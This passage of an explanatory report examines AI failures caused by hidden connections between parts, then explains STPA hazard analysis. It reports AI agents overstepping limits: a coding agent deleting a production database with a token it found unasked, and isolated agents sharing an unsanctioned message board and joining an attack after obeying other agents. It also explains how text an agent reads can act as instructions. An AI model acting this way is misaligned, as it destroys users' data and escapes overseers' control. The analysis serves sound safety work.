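People drew two lessons from the PocketOS incident. Mondoo, a security company, listed the failed controls and concluded that "None of these are AI problems". In its view, a junior engineer could have done the same damage through the same gaps. ITPro saw the incident as an example of the risk of letting agents make decisions autonomously. Abdelwahab leaned towards ITPro's view, writing that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

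Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. When critics told him he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to the Australian Computer Society. He accepted one fault in a reply quoted by PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." All of them have something to sell or defend, but they largely agree on the facts.

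The agent's actions are stronger evidence of poor judgement than its better-known explanation of them. It deleted storage that nobody had asked it to touch, using a token that nobody had given it. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession, but a language model generates such an explanation in response to the question, and it may not describe what led to the action. One rule the agent quoted against itself banned destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and so did not cover this deletion. The agent may well have broken Crane's own project rules, however.

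A junior engineer could have done the same damage, as Mondoo's comparison suggests, but seems less likely to have done it. Few people who hit a login problem in staging would search unrelated files for another password and then delete a volume. The agent's poor judgement better explains why the database disappeared that Friday, since the token had already been in its file without causing harm.

Treating the incident as a coupling failure seems more useful for preventing a repeat than treating it as poor judgement by the agent. If the token had only been able to manage domains, the same bad guess would have produced an error message. If the agent had stopped to ask, PocketOS would have kept its database, but the token would still have been available to the next agent or a thief. The incident counts as unmodelled coupling because the founder says he did not know what the token could do, and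 Railway confirms how broad its permissions were. The loss also depended on the agent's poor judgement.

Other deletions are better explained by poor judgement. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. A year later, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database, which backups only partly restored. Wide permissions made that error more damaging, but neither case seems to have depended on a connection that would have surprised the people in charge. Crane, by contrast, would have been surprised to find the live database on a list of everything his agent could reach.

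### Why any text can act as an instruction

Files, web pages and messages can affect an agent through the instructions they contain, as well as through other contents such as the token in the file.

An ordinary program keeps its instructions apart from its data. The bread pipeline expects a number in the "units sold" column, and if somebody types "order double tomorrow" there, it stops with an error or skips the row. A language model receives one run of text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the contents of every file and web page its tools return. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. This training makes a model less likely to obey a sentence in a spreadsheet, but the model can still do so.

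Text can lead an agent to cause harm even when its writer intended none. An old note in a project folder might tell staff to empty the forecasts folder before each run, which was sensible until another team began to rely on the files. A person would probably notice the note's date and ask somebody, but an agent might follow it. In a milder case, Grok 4 searched for its own surname, found a joke about itself and repeated it.

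An agent's upstream side is therefore much larger than the bread forecaster's. If an agent reads email and searches the web, its upstream side includes anyone who can send it a message or publish a page.

### A message board among isolated agents

An agent can also read text written by other agents, even when its developers never planned for them to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with many agents working on separate tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had shared an unsanctioned message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted more than 70,000 messages and files posted between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

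The agents were connected through a package store, an internal service that OpenAI had provided so that each agent could install the software it needed. They all used the same store, and METR's understanding is that nobody had designed it to keep its users apart. A diagram with an arrow from the store to each agent would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the agents could reach one another.

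An organisation can fail to model a coupling that some of its own staff have observed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) discloses that an internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

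The agents also had a common cause for using the board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. METR noted that some tasks were impossible by accident. Many agents were therefore stuck at the same time for the same reason, much as Waymo's cars were when the traffic signals lost power.

Messages on the board then worked as instructions. OpenAI reported that agents "did not consistently distrust goals" that other agents passed along. In one exchange, an agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

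The shared store was a consequential unmodelled coupling, since METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. But it does not explain the attack itself. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their tasks, and "poor judgement" understates this. METR's evidence is unusually direct because its investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and read the agents' raw reasoning. However, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, so the smaller details deserve more caution than the main finding.

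### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also cause trouble in teams that people set up deliberately. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work and eight coders each wrote one part. The coders could not contact one another. Each team or single agent had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and the researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

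The researchers chose two goals that no program could meet together. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. If the program treats x of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

500 + 35x.

The budget therefore allows 14 treatments, so it would miss at least half of the 28 sepsis cases. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measures which goal the agents gave up, so low safety scores usually went with lower spending.

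Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

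They attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 18 points after the analysis allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, to 17 after allowing for whether any had noticed harm, and to 4 after allowing for whether any had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

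The largest drop came at the last step. Agents often saw the harm and left it alone, which suggests that the main trouble was a division of labour that gave nobody the job of checking the result, rather than a hidden connection between the parts. Nor was it quite poor judgement by any one agent, because developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it disagreed would cause different problems.

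The 84% needs some caution because the Claude model that labelled the agents' behaviour was first told how each run had turned out. This could have influenced its labels, even though it had to support each one with a quotation. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. There, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A manager who tests a model on its own, or in a team on one task, can't safely predict how a team will do on another task.

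The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

### Agents that share a budget

Agents that work for different people can affect one another through whatever they share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated researchers whose agents shared one overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that would need 288 million tokens of model output, but the budget was 100 million. Some jobs mattered much more than others, so the best plan was to run those and drop the rest.

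A single agent acting for all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other, the figures fell to 30% and 12%. Larger groups also had more agents that did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted dropped from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank each other's jobs without consent, but agents running some of the other models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

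The agents had been told about the shared budget and had tools for viewing and managing it, so this was not an unmodelled coupling. They still coordinated badly. Adding a team lead improved results at every group size, which resembles what Srinivasan and colleagues found.

Another of the simulations depends on how messages are delivered, which a designer could easily get wrong. Personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of completed runs. The software delivered other agents' messages in the same form as messages from the user, and an agent could place the order before the next delivery. As with the flood warnings in Atlanta, the designers had provided a channel for the information,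 but the information arrived too late.

Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agent then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. House rules against ordering too early had helped less.

Agents sometimes did better with less communication. In a simulated clinic where agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Without messages, they could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough. The researchers designed all of these artificial scenarios to create conflict, so the percentages do not predict how often real assistants will get an order wrong.

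Agents can interfere with one another even if they exchange no messages. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that shared a resource able to complete eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs when the agents' prompts contained no number, 5.1 when all nine prompts contained the same number, and 7.25 when each contained a different one. The same-number and different-number conditions had almost the same total number of requests for the main option, but differed in how evenly those requests were spread across the groups.

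Identical models that read identical text tend to make the same choice at the same moment, as the Waymos did when they honked at one another. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt was enough to break this pattern in Sol and Gemini, but not in Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time.

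## How often do AI systems fail this way?

Several studies count the causes of AI failures, but none has a category for unmodelled coupling. Most of their categories are based on which part failed, and a coupling can make almost any part fail. One engineer could reasonably file the Cloudflare outage under configuration and another under software crashes. The categories also differ from study to study, so adding their percentages would be meaningless.

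### One pipeline at Google

The oldest of these counts, *How ML Breaks* (2020), by Google engineers Papasian and Underwood, covers outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. It classifies each outage by whether it had to do with machine learning and whether it had to do with the pipeline being a distributed system (one that spreads its work over many computers). Of 96 failures, 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning, according to Huyen's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*. Many of these came from errors in scheduling jobs or in joining data from different sources.

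*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a set of slides by a Google colleague, gives different figures for the same review, with 30% of the causes "inherent to ML" and 40% inherent to distributed systems. Huyen's figures leave 37.5% for machine learning. The two may differ only because "inherent to" is a stricter test than "related to".

Neither version gives the share of failures caused by unmodelled couplings, and classifying failures by whether they involve machine learning doesn't provide it. A dead disk is unrelated to machine learning, but it is a broken part, not a coupling. A model that gets worse because another team recalibrated a signal could count as a machine-learning failure, although the change reached the model through a coupling. McGlohon's list of common problems includes a closer match, unexpected interactions between systems, but gives no percentage for it.

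Huyen expected ordinary software failures to become a smaller share of all failures as tools improved. The later studies can't test this prediction because they cover services that run language models, which have different weak points from a pipeline that trains models on fresh data.

### Microsoft's incident records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to analyse the causes of severe incidents for which engineers had written a detailed explanation. The paper omits the number of incidents because company policy barred publishing it.

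Two researchers independently assigned each incident a single main cause. Their agreement on causes was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They reported the best of several labelling rounds, so 0.93 somewhat overstates their agreement.

| Main cause | Share | How it relates to unmodelled coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Mostly hardware failures such as worn-out chips, plus network and storage faults |
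| Configuration | 24.5% | Includes updates to one component that clash with another (6.4%) |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Includes bugs that span several systems (6.3%) |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | Impossible to tell |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | Mixes outdated dependencies with expired passwords and other slips |

The clashing updates and the bugs that span several systems come closest, and together they make up 12.7% of the incidents. A looser count would include two more groups, for a total of 24.4%. In the first (6.7%), software failed to check data that the model needed. For example, an upload service accepted a badly formatted dataset and passed it to other services that could not use it. In the second (5.0%), a setting was missing, or a fixed limit was too low when traffic surged.

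Between an eighth and a quarter of these severe incidents therefore clearly involved a connection between parts. The true share could be higher, since an operator who installs an outdated dependency may also trigger this kind of failure. But the categories don't record whether the builders knew about the connection, so the share involving unmodelled connections could be much lower.

People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in its other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference. The higher rate also suggests that the monitors missed some failures that customers didn't report either.

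*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later Microsoft study, covers all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs language models. Five engineers each labelled about 31 incidents. A second labelling of 31 incidents agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.89.

They attributed 60% of the incidents to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. When an incident had several causes, they chose the one mentioned first in its written summary. This may favour symptoms, because people often begin a summary with what they noticed first.

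Wrong or missing headers are the nearest match to a coupling, and accounted for about 20 incidents, or 13% of the total. A header is information sent with a request that specifies how the receiving software should handle it. In these incidents, one component sent something that another did not expect.

Timeouts were the largest group of inference engine failures, at about 38 incidents, but the paper's count doesn't show how many came from a mismatch between parts. In one case that did, the front end stopped waiting for long requests and reported a timeout, while the back end finished them and reported success. Both parts worked, but they were built on different assumptions about how long a request could take. An ordinary shortage of chips can produce the same error message, and the count doesn't separate these causes.

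At least on this platform, severe incidents rarely disturbed several services at once. Only six of the 156 incidents affected more than one endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model.

### What providers tell the public

Outsiders learn about faults mainly from the status pages where providers announce them. For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024. Only 33 included a post-mortem, so the researchers measured how often services failed and how quickly they recovered, but did not count causes.

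One of the 33 is about a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. OpenAI took 2 hours and 43 minutes to identify the problem and another 10 minutes to put a fix in place. It published its explanation a week later.

The newest count comes from *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), an archive of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions at companies that train their own models, each lasting between one hour and a day and affecting services that software developers use. Where the provider stated a cause, 27% of the disruptions came from an upstream cloud service, 20% from a deployment or configuration change, 19% from overload, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing.

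But the companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports. If that proportion holds for the 709 disruptions, the percentages are based on only about 35 of them, and the 27% represents nine or ten events. Companies may also be more willing to name a cause when someone else is at fault, which would inflate the share for cloud services.

When an upstream cloud service fails, the failure reaches the AI company through a coupling the company usually knows about, because it knows it depends on the servers it rents. Such a failure counts as unmodelled only if the company misjudged the dependence, for instance by keeping its backup system with the same supplier. Failures caused by deployment and configuration changes are more likely to involve unmodelled couplings, but Wu's categories do not separate a mistyped setting from a sensible change that broke something elsewhere.

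Wu also used the archive to measure how disruptions at AI companies affect activity elsewhere. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell to about 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). Programs that were already running traded as before, so the traders apparently needed AI to write their software but not to run it. This method can reveal a dependence that nobody has declared, though it can't identify which traders relied on which service.

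Outage counts also miss failures that don't interrupt anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents in one working agent system. During each incident, every monitor showed normal operation, and people discovered the problem hours to months later. The paper contrasts these with the 156 Microsoft incidents, which were "loud by nature".

Reports from people who run models themselves show a similar pattern to the provider studies. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models. The main difficulties were in the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than in the models themselves. Many of these were probably couplings, but users mostly report failures they can see, so this sample, like the provider studies, underrepresents the ones they can't.

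### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor collect events from many companies and industries, and both rely heavily on the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which analysed 9,705 news articles from three such collections, cautions that these collections contain what companies choose to announce or what courts, regulators and journalists reveal. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

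*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harmful event and an entry in an incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident.

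The effects of these filters multiply. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a dull one has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic failures would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the dull ones. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many dramatic failures. A robotaxi crash passes the filters easily. A sepsis model that has slowly lost accuracy since a change of diagnosis codes may not get past the second filter, because the doctors see only a patient who got treatment late.

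Even when an incident database includes a coupling failure, the entry may not mention the coupling. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* states that the agent deleted the data after "misinterpreting a routine task", and describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of customer records. It does not mention that the agent found a token in an unrelated file, that the token had wide permissions, or that the backups were stored on the same volume as the data. Anyone counting causes from this summary would attribute the failure to the model alone.

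The entry's labels cover the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI's task, but not what the AI was connected to. The labels are also unreliable. The summary is AI-generated, and the entry lists PocketOS, which serves car rental businesses, under "Real estate". The AI Incident Database is more useful here because it keeps a copy of the Cyber Security News article, which describes both the token and the backups. A researcher could identify the connections from the article if the journalist had found them.

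Another entry, OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026 and that the companies confirmed the outages. The timing suggests a common cause, but Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* found no public evidence that one cloud or network failure was behind all of them, and noted that Google had not posted an incident on its status page. The cause is undisclosed, as it is for the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan.

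Shared causes are easier to establish when the supplier is large and admits the fault. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) attributes a significant portion of AI downtime to cloud outages, including Amazon's on 20 October 2025, which led to more than 315,000 reports from US users. Those reports reflect how many people noticed and complained, so they can't be converted into a share of failures.

Better analysis can't fully make up for missing information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work in which language models suggest possible causes from incident reports, but a model can't infer an access token's permissions from an article that doesn't mention the token. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have much fuller data on their own systems but little incentive to share what they find.

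### What operators must report

Compulsory reporting could close part of this gap. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

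The Act's article on serious incidents requires the supplier to investigate and take corrective action, but does not explicitly require it to name the outside services involved. The technical documentation rules come closer, since they require a description of how a high-risk system interacts with outside hardware and software. But the supplier writes that description before the system goes on the market, so it contains the connections the builders already know about.

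In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, under a standing order it amended in June 2025. The report form covers the vehicle, the road, the weather and any injuries, and includes a written account of the crash. It has no separate entry for outside services such as mobile networks or remote assistance. The order also applies only to crashes, so a company doesn't have to report that its fleet stopped in the road during a blackout if no vehicle hit anything.

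### Causes without rates

The studies with the best information on causes don't include enough data to calculate how often a typical system fails. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 incidents, about 12 a week, but did not publish how many models or requests the platform handled. Chu and colleagues counted 157 incidents affecting ChatGPT in about 18 months, or roughly two a week, but OpenAI explained few of them. We therefore can't calculate from these sources how many failures through unmodelled couplings a typical AI system has in a year.

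The evidence shows only that failures outside the model are common wherever researchers have counted them, and that up to a quarter of severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' sample visibly involved a connection between parts. That figure includes some connections the engineers must have known about, but it misses silent failures and incidents filed under other causes. None of these studies can show whether it overestimates or underestimates the share caused by unmodelled coupling.

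## How does STPA search for hazards?

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could do harm. Engineers use it to find the connections in a new system that could cause trouble, because counts of past failures can't identify them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that examines the commands and information passing between the parts of a system, whereas older methods look mainly for parts that break.

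### Methods built around failures

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, consider each way a component could fail, and trace the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team searches a design for deviations from intended conditions, such as no flow in a pipe, and considers the causes and consequences of each.

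These methods suited electromechanical machines. Engineers can measure the rate at which a valve wears out and, if failures are independent, combine such rates into an estimate for the whole machine. Software doesn't wear out, but it can cause harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation they didn't expect.

In the bread example, an engineer using FMEA would ask what happens if the till server's disk fails. The engineer would be less likely to find the problem with the bag of rolls, because the tills and the pipeline were both working. A HAZOP team might come closer by considering a sales figure that is too low, since a deviation can occur without a broken part.

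In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalled becoming discouraged around 2000 because engineers' diligent safety analysis seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed the assumption that accidents come from component failures, and developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on which STPA is based.

### Accidents in which every part works

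STAMP treats a loss as the result of inadequate control. To be safe, a system has to stay within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a tank or a minimum distance between aircraft. A broken part can push the system past a limit, but so can parts that work as designed and interact badly.

The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The devices and the ferries had both worked, but nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

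The same kind of mistake as the one with the bag of rolls had more serious results in 2014, when a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson analyses the accident using STAMP in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that this liquid did not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The liquid and the pellets reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas as well, and the reactor burst even though the safety devices had worked as designed.

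STAMP describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, which is its internal picture of what it controls, and uses that model to choose its next action. If the model is wrong, a controller can cause harm even when it follows its rules perfectly.

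### Google's quota rightsizer

Google engineers describe an outage of this kind in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the rightsizer checks how much each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it was given.

In 2021, the rightsizer received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below its actual usage. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene if the new quota was wrong, but it didn't notify anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. The article does not name the service or give the length of the outage.

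### State the losses and hazards

In the first step of STPA, the people with a stake in a system decide which losses they will not accept. These can include injuries, but also lost money, data or trust. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Google's article does not list the rightsizer's losses and hazards, but in the Handbook's format they might read:

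- **Loss L-1:** People cannot use a Google product.
- **Hazard H-1:** A service has, or is due to receive, a smaller quota than it needs. [L-1]

A hazard may not cause a loss immediately. A service with too small a quota might get through a quiet night and fail when traffic rises in the morning. Because the hazard's definition includes the words "or is due to receive", the system entered the hazard when the rightsizer scheduled the cut, which left several weeks to cancel it before it took effect. The Google engineers find it useful to count those weeks as part of the hazard because this gives them more time to prevent an outage.

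A hazard also has to be something the designers can control, so the analysts must decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. Similarly, Waymo cannot prevent a flood, so the hazard would be a car entering deep water.

Analysts can miss an unmodelled coupling when they draw this system boundary. If they include the rightsizer and the quota system but leave out the programs that measure usage, they may assume the usage figure is correct. They can also miss a loss because they don't know whom to ask. The bread forecasting team would not ask the staffing team which losses it wanted to avoid, because the forecasters didn't know that the staffing team used their file.

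Each hazard leads to a constraint, usually its opposite. Here, the constraint is that every service must have the quota it needs. The Handbook also recommends constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For the rightsizer, one would be that if a service is due to receive too small a quota, somebody must find out in time to stop the cut. Google's delay left time to stop the cut but did not ensure that anybody found out.

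### Draw the control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the control loops. Controllers go above the things they control, with control actions on the downward arrows and feedback on the upward ones. A simplified version for the rightsizer has two loops:

| Controller | Controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightsizer | Quota system | Reduce a service's quota | The service's current usage |
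| Engineers | Pending quota cuts | Stop a cut | None in 2021 |

In the Handbook's method, analysts work out what feedback a controller needs by writing down what it is responsible for, what it must know to do that, and what information could provide that knowledge. For example, engineers responsible for stopping a bad cut must know that a cut is pending, so they need a notice. The analysts can therefore see that the notice is missing from the engineers' loop before considering how anything might go wrong.

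Software engineers more often use data-flow diagrams, which show how data and requests move between programs. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus compares a sample data-flow diagram of 33 boxes, which is simpler than most at Google, with a typical control structure for a Google system, which has 10 to 15. There are 33 × 32 = 1,056 possible one-way connections between 33 boxes, and 132 between 12.

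The labels on the arrows probably help even more than the smaller number of boxes. An arrow in a data-flow diagram shows that data passes from one program to another, but not whether the data is an instruction or information for a decision. A control structure labels each arrow as one or the other, so the analysts know what to ask about it. Holthaus gives the example of a Google system drawn with only four boxes. As soon as the team had drawn it, they noticed that one controller was not getting enough information for its decisions.

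The diagram is smaller because it omits details, which may include a coupling. The single arrow for "current usage" stands for several data collectors and a complicated calculation. Holthaus found that teaching people to choose the right level of detail was a major challenge in a two-day workshop. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a simple diagram and adding sensors and other details in the last step, so analysts can still find a coupling hidden inside an arrow if they return to that arrow.

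They also note that a control structure does not usually capture physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. A diagram of one Waymo car's horn and sensors would not show that the car was in a parking lot full of other Waymos.

### Test each control action

In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are control actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. They consider four ways in which each action on the diagram could be unsafe. For the action "reduce a service's quota", the results might be:

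- **Not given:** The rightsizer leaves an idle service's quota alone when another service needs the capacity.
- **Given:** The rightsizer reduces a service's quota below what the service needs.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order:** A cut takes effect before engineers have had time to check it.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** This does not apply, because a cut is a single command.

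Google's article includes the case of a quota cut below what the service needs, and the other examples are invented. Written out in full, Google's case becomes:

**Unsafe control action UCA-1:** The rightsizer reduces a service's quota when the new quota is less than the service needs. [H-1]

The context after "when" is essential because the same command is harmless for a nearly idle service. It must describe the real situation rather than the controller's information about it. "When the usage figure is too low" would be a mistake because it gives one possible cause of the unsafe action, and the analysts might then overlook the others.

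Leveson and Thomas warn against removing an unsafe control action from the list on the grounds that a safeguard exists. With the rightsizer, for example, an analyst could have argued that a bad cut was harmless because engineers had weeks to stop it, but that safeguard did not work.

They describe the four types as "provably complete", meaning that the types cover every way a known control action can be unsafe. Analysts may still overlook a control action, and they cannot test one that is missing from the diagram.

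Reversing UCA-1 gives a requirement:

**Requirement R-1:** The rightsizer must not reduce a service's quota below what the service currently needs.

The rightsizer's designers would surely have agreed with this requirement before the outage. It is hard to meet because the rightsizer has no direct measure of what a service needs and relies on the usage figure. The analysts still have to work out how the rightsizer could violate the requirement.

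### Write the loss scenarios

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by MIT and Google, divide them into four classes according to where in the loop the trouble starts. The examples in this table are invented:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
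|---|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The usage figure is right, but the rightsizer plans too small a quota | It bases the quota on a quiet holiday week |
| Feedback | The usage figure is too low | A data collector stops reporting |
| Control path | The rightsizer sends a safe command, but the quota system doesn't receive it correctly | A command to restore a quota gets lost |
| Controlled process | The quota system receives a safe command but doesn't carry it out correctly | It cuts the wrong service's quota |

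When the Google engineers analysed the rightsizer, a feedback scenario quickly stood out:

**Scenario S-1:** The rightsizer works as designed but reduces a service's quota below what the service needs [UCA-1] because the usage figure is too low. Several data collectors supply the figure through a complicated calculation, part of which has gone wrong.

This scenario is unfinished by the Handbook's standard, because the analysts must also explain why the feedback is wrong before they can prevent it. Google did not disclose in its article what went wrong with the figure in 2021. But a very similar Google outage, which stopped Gmail, YouTube and other services for 47 minutes on 14 December 2020, shows what the explanation could look like.

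SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's explanation. Google registered its User ID Service, which handles logins, with a new quota system in October 2020, but left parts of the old system in place that reported the service's usage as zero. After a grace period, automated tools cut the service's quota. Google's checks against unintended cuts did not cover a single service reporting zero load. The rightsizer article gives a different year and does not mention the December outage, so the two may be separate incidents.

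With a cause like that, S-1 leads to a specific requirement, for example:

**Requirement R-2:** The rightsizer must not act on a usage figure that conflicts with other evidence, such as a figure of zero for a service that is answering requests.

Google does not list the changes it made after analysing the rightsizer. Its engineers wrote that the solutions involved redesigning parts of the system that had seemed unrelated.

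The weeks of silence need their own scenario, in which the engineers are the controller. The unsafe control action is that they do not stop a pending cut when the new quota is too small, and the scenario is that nobody has told them about it. The requirement is then:

**Requirement R-3:** The system must notify a service's engineers of a pending cut early enough for them to stop it.

R-3 would need careful wording. Holthaus describes an outage, possibly the same one, in which software scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. Indicators showed that the action was coming, but no engineers were monitoring them. A new line on a dashboard could therefore satisfy a loosely worded requirement even if no engineers were watching the dashboard.

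The article does not say whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. It illustrates the steps well but is only weak evidence that STPA can predict failures.

### Why engineers understood the feedback less well

Before the analysis, Google's engineers had looked closely at how the rightsizer calculated a new quota and whether it reliably sent the right command. They understood less about where the usage figure came from. They often found the same imbalance as they applied STPA to more systems. Holthaus wrote that most software developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend less time, "if any", on the feedback path.

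One likely reason is that the control path is what the team was asked to build. A team building a tool to reduce quotas will test whether it reduces them. The usage figure comes from outside the tool, often from software another team maintains, and Holthaus found that developers tended to assume a neighbouring system would always behave perfectly.

Bad feedback is also easy to miss because it can look normal. A failed command often produces an error message, but a usage figure that is too low is still a valid number. Google usually sets reliability targets for individual components, such as how often a service should answer without an error. A program could meet its target while sending the wrong figure every time. The new diabetes codes in the sepsis study also looked normal.

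### Other places a coupling can enter

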